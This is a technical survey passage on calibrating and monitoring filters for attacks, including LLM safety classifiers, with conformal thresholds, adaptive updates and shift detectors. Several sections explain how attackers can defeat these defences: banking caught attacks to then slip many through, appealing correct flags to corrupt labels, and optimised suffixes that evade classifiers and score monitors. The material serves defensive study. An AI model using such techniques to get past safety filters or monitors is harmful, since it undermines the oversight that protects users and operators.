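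In a filter with ten calibration parts and a 1% target, the rule flags a message when its score is above at least two of the ten thresholds. If the score is above all ten, an attacker has to raise nine of them above the score to get the message through.

Scholten and Günnemann state that the vote keeps the target error rate on clean data, but they chose two votes by treating the ten decisions as independent. All ten concern the same message, so a benign message with an unusually high score tends to exceed several thresholds at once. With 99 benign messages in each part, a direct calculation gives a false positive rate of about 1.9%, nearly twice the target. An operator who uses this method should calibrate the final vote on separate clean data.

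*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), which introduced the CAS smoothing method, covers an attacker who modifies calibration inputs without adding or deleting any. It computes a conservative threshold by solving an optimisation problem, which takes a few minutes. The paper combines this threshold with bounds on the scores of edited test inputs, so one guarantee can cover attacks on both calibration and test inputs. A filter can also combine the two defences when the attacker replaces calibration examples. It moves t by m ranks to allow for the replacements, then compares t with the highest score that each incoming message could have had before editing.

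## Can a threshold be corrected while the classifier is in use?

An operator who learns whether past decisions were right can adjust the threshold as messages arrive. A simple rule for doing this keeps the average error near its target for any sequence of messages, even one that an attacker writes in response to the filter. But the rule controls only the average over time, so an attacker may still be able to cause many errors in a short period.

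### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the rule for prediction sets. To apply it to the miss rate, number the attacks that reach the filter from 1 to T. The filter judges attack i with the threshold that the conformal rule gives for a working level α_i, instead of the target α. Let e_i be 1 if the filter misses the attack and 0 if it catches it. The next level is

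α_{i+1} = α_i + γ(α − e_i),

where γ is a step size that the operator chooses. A miss lowers the level by γ(1 − α), which lowers the threshold and makes the filter stricter. A catch raises the level by γα. Below level 0 the filter flags everything, and above level 1 it flags nothing. Benign messages face the current threshold but do not change it.

The long-run bound has a short proof:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. No step is longer than γ. Below 0 the filter cannot miss an attack, so the next step goes up, and above 1 it misses every attack, so the next step goes down.
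2. Adding up all the updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(Tα − number of misses). Since the level cannot have moved far, the number of misses must be close to Tα.

The average miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT).

With γ = 0.01, 10,000 attacks and a starting level of 0.01, this is (0.99 + 0.01)/100, or one percentage point. If the target is 1%, the average miss rate lies between 0% and 2%. The same two steps also give a tighter upper limit: the misses exceed Tα by at most (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is two here, so the filter misses at most 102 of the 10,000 attacks. Only the lower limit needs the full percentage point, to allow for a filter that catches more attacks than the target requires.

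The proof doesn't refer to a distribution, so it holds even if the calibration sample is a poor guide to the attacks. At a 1% target, γ = 0.01 is a large step, because a single miss lowers the level from 1% to 0.01%. The marginal rule needs 9,999 attack examples to support a level that low, and with fewer, the filter flags everything after one miss. With γ = 0.001, a miss lowers the level only to 0.9%, but the filter takes longer to react when attacks change, and the limit on misses rises from 102 to 111.

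Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a 10% target and γ = 0.005. Coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. With a fixed level, coverage for some stocks moved far from the target, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The setting favours the method because the true volatility is known by the next day and no attacker moves the market to defeat the prediction.

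### What an attacker can do with an average

An attacker can build up an allowance of misses by sending messages that are easy to catch, then use it all at once. Suppose γ, the target and the starting level are all 0.01, and attackers first send 9,000 crude messages that score higher than nearly all calibration attacks. The filter catches them, and the level rises by 0.0001 each time, from 0.01 to 0.91. The threshold is then high enough to miss 91% of the calibration attacks. The attackers switch to messages that score lower than any calibration attack, and about 92 of these get through in a row before the level is back near zero. The miss rate over the whole period is still 1.0%, which satisfies the bound.

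If attackers send only low-scoring messages, the filter can catch them only by flagging everything. Each miss lowers the level by 0.0099 and each catch raises it by 0.0001, so after every miss the filter flags everything until it has caught about 99 more attacks. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the filter blocks about 99,000 messages, nearly all benign, for each attack it lets through.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a method could meet the long-run target this way without looking at the data. For a 1% miss rate, it would flag everything 99% of the time and nothing the other 1%. They produced this behaviour in an experiment by feeding the adaptive method stock returns ordered by score instead of date. On most days, the method returned the trivial interval, which contains every possible value.

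Missing labels are a more ordinary problem. Reviewers see the messages that the filter flags, but the operator learns of a missed attack only if someone reports it. Suppose victims report a quarter of the missed attacks, so the other three quarters never lead to a threshold update. With a 1% target, the recorded miss rate settles at 1% while the true rate is about 3.9%.

Wrong labels do similar damage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies a version that updates the threshold directly. If the system records 300 errors as successes in 10,000 decisions, the paper's bound on the gap between the average error and the target widens by 3.03 percentage points. Successes recorded as errors push the threshold the other way, so the two kinds of mistake largely cancel if they are equally common. One remedy in the paper is to ignore feedback that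 cannot be true, such as a reported miss when the filter was flagging everything.

When the rule controls the false positive rate and uses users' appeals to correct the threshold, attackers can supply wrong labels by appealing correct flags. At a 1% target, one successful appeal of this kind raises the threshold's level as much as 99 correctly passed benign messages lower it.

### Guarantees for each threshold and group

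To rule out alternating between extremes, Bastani and colleagues divide the possible thresholds into ranges and let the operator name groups of inputs, which may overlap. For a filter, these groups might be languages, message lengths or types of sender. The error rate must then approach the target within every combination of group and threshold range. A filter that sometimes flags everything fails this test, because its miss rate on those occasions is 0% instead of 1%.

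The method tracks how far the number of misses is above or below target for each combination of group and threshold range. When a message arrives, it checks the records for that message's groups to find two neighbouring ranges, one with too many misses so far and one with too few. It then chooses at random between thresholds at the boundary of the two ranges, with probabilities set so that the expected errors offset each other. If every range has had too many misses, it uses the strictest threshold, and if every range has had too few, it uses the most lenient one.

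The guarantee holds against an attacker who sees all past thresholds and labels, as long as the scores of new attacks are not concentrated in a tiny range. Adding a little noise to the scores ensures this. In the test with sorted stock returns, the method followed the scores and gave prediction intervals of the right width. In another test, Bastani and colleagues added different amounts of noise to 20 overlapping groups of trading days. Their method met its target in each group, but adaptive conformal inference did not.

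For a combination that has occurred n times, the error rate differs from the target by at most roughly 1/√n times a factor that grows with the number of combinations. Even without that factor, the margin is ten percentage points after 100 attacks, and reducing it to one point takes 10,000 attacks in every combination. The guarantee also does not limit false positives. If attacks score as low as ordinary messages, the method has to flag the ordinary messages too.

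### Working with few labels

Methods for adversarial sequences typically assume that the true label is available at every step, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. At each step, their system either makes a prediction and gets no feedback, or obtains the true label and makes no prediction. Because it chooses at random when to obtain the label, it can estimate without bias how every candidate threshold would have performed so far. It then favours the thresholds with the best estimated record.

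Over T steps, the method requests about T^(2/3) labels, or 464 when T is 10,000. The guarantee is weak at that length, since with 32 candidate thresholds it allows expected coverage to be up to 22 percentage points below the operator's target. Reducing the shortfall to one point takes about 105 million steps. Part of the shortfall comes from counting each label request as an error.

In practice the method did much better than its bound. Skalse and colleagues tested it with a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 risk classes. The classifier was trained only on plain prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on plain prompts to 59.1% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. The method needed somewhat larger prediction sets than adaptive conformal inference to reach the same coverage, but it used labels for only about 5% of prompts, while adaptive conformal inference used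 every label. Both the guarantee and the test assume that the attacker fixed the whole sequence of inputs in advance, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who sends variants and watches which ones pass.

### Detecting a change from scores alone

Without labels, an operator can still check whether recent scores are distributed like older reference scores. A standard check is the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each possible cut-off, it compares the share of recent scores below the cut-off with the share of reference scores below it. The test statistic is the largest difference. If 2% of the reference scores and 30% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.28.

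A test designed for one use raises too many false alarms when an operator runs it repeatedly. If a test with a 5% false alarm rate is run daily on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an operator who recalculated an ordinary confidence bound with every new observation. The bound had a 10% error rate at any one sample size, but the share of runs in which it was wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%.

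Betting tests avoid the problem. They start with a stake of 1 and bet on the conformal p-value of each new message. In the version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use, a bet multiplies the stake by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and depends only on earlier p-values. Choosing ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values, which here means unusually high scores. A p-value of 0.02 then multiplies the stake by 1.48, and one of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. If the messages are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform and the factor averages 1, so no strategy can expect to make money. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, turns this into a bound that holds for all time: the chance that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An operator who raises the alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs.

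If every new p-value is close to zero, the stake grows by half with each message and passes 100 after 12 messages. If only 5% of messages have such p-values and the rest look as before, the full bet tends to lose money. A bet one fifth the size would gain, but would typically need about 1,450 messages to reach 100.

The bound requires independent p-values. The standard method produces them by ranking each message among all the earlier ones, including those that arrived while the classifier was in use. If an operator instead ranks every message against one fixed calibration sample, the p-values are no longer independent, as in the batch tests described earlier, and a long enough test may raise the alarm even though the traffic hasn't changed.

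Score monitors have a more basic weakness when attacks are rare. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of scores at or below each value. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, even a complete change in the attacks' scores alters any of these shares by at most 0.1 percentage points. Between two windows of 100 scores, chance alone often produces differences above ten points. Such a monitor can detect a large attack campaign or a change in benign traffic, but it gives almost no information about the miss rate on ordinary days.

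### Monitoring the error itself

If labels are available, even late, an operator can test directly whether the classifier's error rate has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower confidence bound on the error rate in use. The lower bound stays valid however often the operator checks it. Their test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance that the operator sets. If the error rate never rises by more than that tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, even if the inputs have changed.

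A test of such an alarm used prediction sets for photographs, with a 10% error target and a tolerance of five percentage points. Adding fog changed the inputs at every intensity, but only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds for a related method that the expected detection delay is inversely related to the increase in error, so an attacker who raises the miss rate only slightly can go unnoticed for longer.

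When the data may drift, the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. Suppose a filter misses 1% of its first 10,000 attacks and 11% after that. If the test tolerates a rise of five percentage points, the average crosses the alarm level only after another 10,000 attacks, even without sampling error. Starting a new test at every time step solves this, but the chance of ever having a false alarm is no longer small. The guarantee is instead that false alarms are at least a certain number of steps apart on average. Prinster and colleagues set that number to 20,000 in their experiments, which would allow about 50 false alarms a day in a service that tests a million messages daily.

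Prinster and colleagues run two betting tests in parallel. The first uses only the inputs. The second scores each input together with its true label, and once the first test detects a change, the second reweights the calibration data to account for it. If the reweighting works, the second test raises no alarm and the operator can keep using the classifier. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the second does, the likely cause is a change in how labels depend on inputs, as in the earlier example of the hijacked website.

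On three data sets where that relation changed, the betting tests raised the alarm after 115 to 192 observations on average. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 475 to 813 at the same 1% false alarm rate. The false alarm bound for reweighted tests assumes that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper left this assumption out. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and say it holds in the setting they tested.

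### Four safety classifiers and five shifts

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a score monitor on four classifiers that screen prompts for language models. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a different source, in one of five forms: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in a mix of languages, harmful text inside long benign documents, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with suffixes that a program had optimised to evade a classifier. The monitor used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm level from 50 streams without a change.

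In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change stayed quiet. The monitor did not overlook a change in any of the other 106. It had raised the alarm too early, or on the matching stream, or both. With the shorter window, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the change on average. The delays, averaged over both windows, varied with the classifier and the kind of change:

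| Classifier | Paraphrases | Mixed languages | Long documents | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Changes are much easier to detect in these streams than in real traffic, because the streams switch from entirely benign to almost entirely harmful. Even a perfect classifier would trigger the alarm, since its scores would jump. When Leong mixed the new prompts into benign ones in a simulation, they had to make up at least 20% of the mixture for the monitor to detect them in 80% of runs. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected them at 4% but took about 930 prompts. DeBERTa's false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of five kinds of benign prompt.

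The monitor did worst on successful attacks, which matter most. Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had lowered DeBERTa's scores and streamed them through DeBERTa. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of the prompts scored like benign ones.

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to correct the prediction sets by reweighting the calibration sample. It estimated the weights with the usual method, which is to train a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. This classifier used the long lists of numbers that represent each prompt inside the safety model. For three of the four models, it separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every calibration example got the lowest weight that the system allowed. Because the weights were all equal, the correction had almost no effect. The effective sample size stayed at its maximum of 300, which normally indicates healthy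 weights, so a routine check would not have caught the failure.

Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights partly solved the problem. On the public jailbreaks, with a 90% target, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers. Leong did not test the compression on the other kinds of change, or measure how often the corrected sets contained both labels, "safe" and "harmful". Such a set always includes the right label but gives no decision. Because the calibration examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, the theory of covariate-shift weighting does not apply, and the improvement is only an experimental result.

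### Looking for an unknown attack method

A monitor that tracks only attacks avoids dilution by benign traffic and can test for a narrower kind of change. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test the null hypothesis that some known attack method explains the current stream of attack prompts. A switch from one known method to another is not supposed to raise the alarm, since an operator who calibrated on all the known methods has already allowed for it.

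Their detector, Persist-3, works on the internal representation that the target language model forms of each prompt. For each known method, it computes a conformal p-value for how typical the prompt is of that method. It then applies a window rule:

1. For each known method, average −log p over the last ten prompts. A high average means that the method explains them badly.
2. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the method that explains them best.
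3. Raise the alarm if this number stays at or above a set level for three prompts in a row.

Each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts. In one set of tests the alarm level was 2.39, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 9% under the best-fitting method. Because the average over the window is taken before the minimum over the known methods, a single method has to fit the whole window. A window that includes a switch between two known methods can therefore cause a false alarm.

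Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four language models, and treated each method in turn as unknown. In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unknown method halfway, the detection rate was 0.458 for Persist-3 and 0.648 for a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that each used a single known method. The cumulative detector can detect weak evidence that persists, while Persist-3 is no longer affected by an old method after 12 prompts.

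Both detectors were worse at detecting new methods that resemble a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how poorly the nearest known method explained the new prompts. An attacker who slightly modifies a known method is therefore less likely to set off the alarm, but the existing threshold may still work against such an attack.

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded streams through two prompt detectors and sent every prompt after an alarm to stricter review. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each system would have stopped or escalated.

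| Prompt detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

If the stricter review stops every attack it receives, the monitors raise the share of attacks stopped by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points. About half or more of the successful attacks still get through. The monitors send an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts in these streams to review, and escalate five to eight additional attacks per 100 extra reviews. The streams contained only attack prompts, so a real system would first have to separate attacks from benign traffic, and the attacks it failed to recognise would never reach the monitor. Detection also weakens if attackers alternate between new and known methods before the window has filled.

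### After an alarm

An alarm justifies stricter review immediately, because no new statistics are needed. The operator can send the whole affected stream to human reviewers or to a slower, more accurate model. Reviewing every message, rather than only those the filter flags, also produces labels for a set of messages that was not selected by the old threshold.

Those labels make recalibration possible, but the alarm doesn't show where to set the new threshold. The original guarantee relied on the calibration sample representing the traffic, and the alarm is evidence that it no longer does. Attacks that passed before the alarm have also already caused harm.

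The messages that triggered the alarm make a poor calibration sample because the monitor selected them for being unusual. Qian and colleagues prove a guarantee for prediction sets after a new attack method is added to the list, provided that the new method's calibration examples arrive after the alarm and exclude the ones that triggered it. Examples from the older methods must also still be exchangeable with those methods' calibration samples. Qian and colleagues did not test this procedure.

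Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% at δ = 5% again takes at least 299 labeled attacks. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, reviewers have to label about 299,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many. Until they finish, the filter has no valid bound on the miss rate, and attackers may change their methods again in the meantime.

Each recalibration also adds to the chance of setting a bad threshold at least once. If each of ten recalibrations independently has a 5% chance of giving a bad threshold, the chance that at least one does is 40%. To keep the total chance within δ without knowing how many recalibrations will follow, an operator can allow the j-th one a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this division for repeated tests. With a 1% target and a total δ of 5%, the first recalibration then needs at least 348 attacks and the tenth at least 806.
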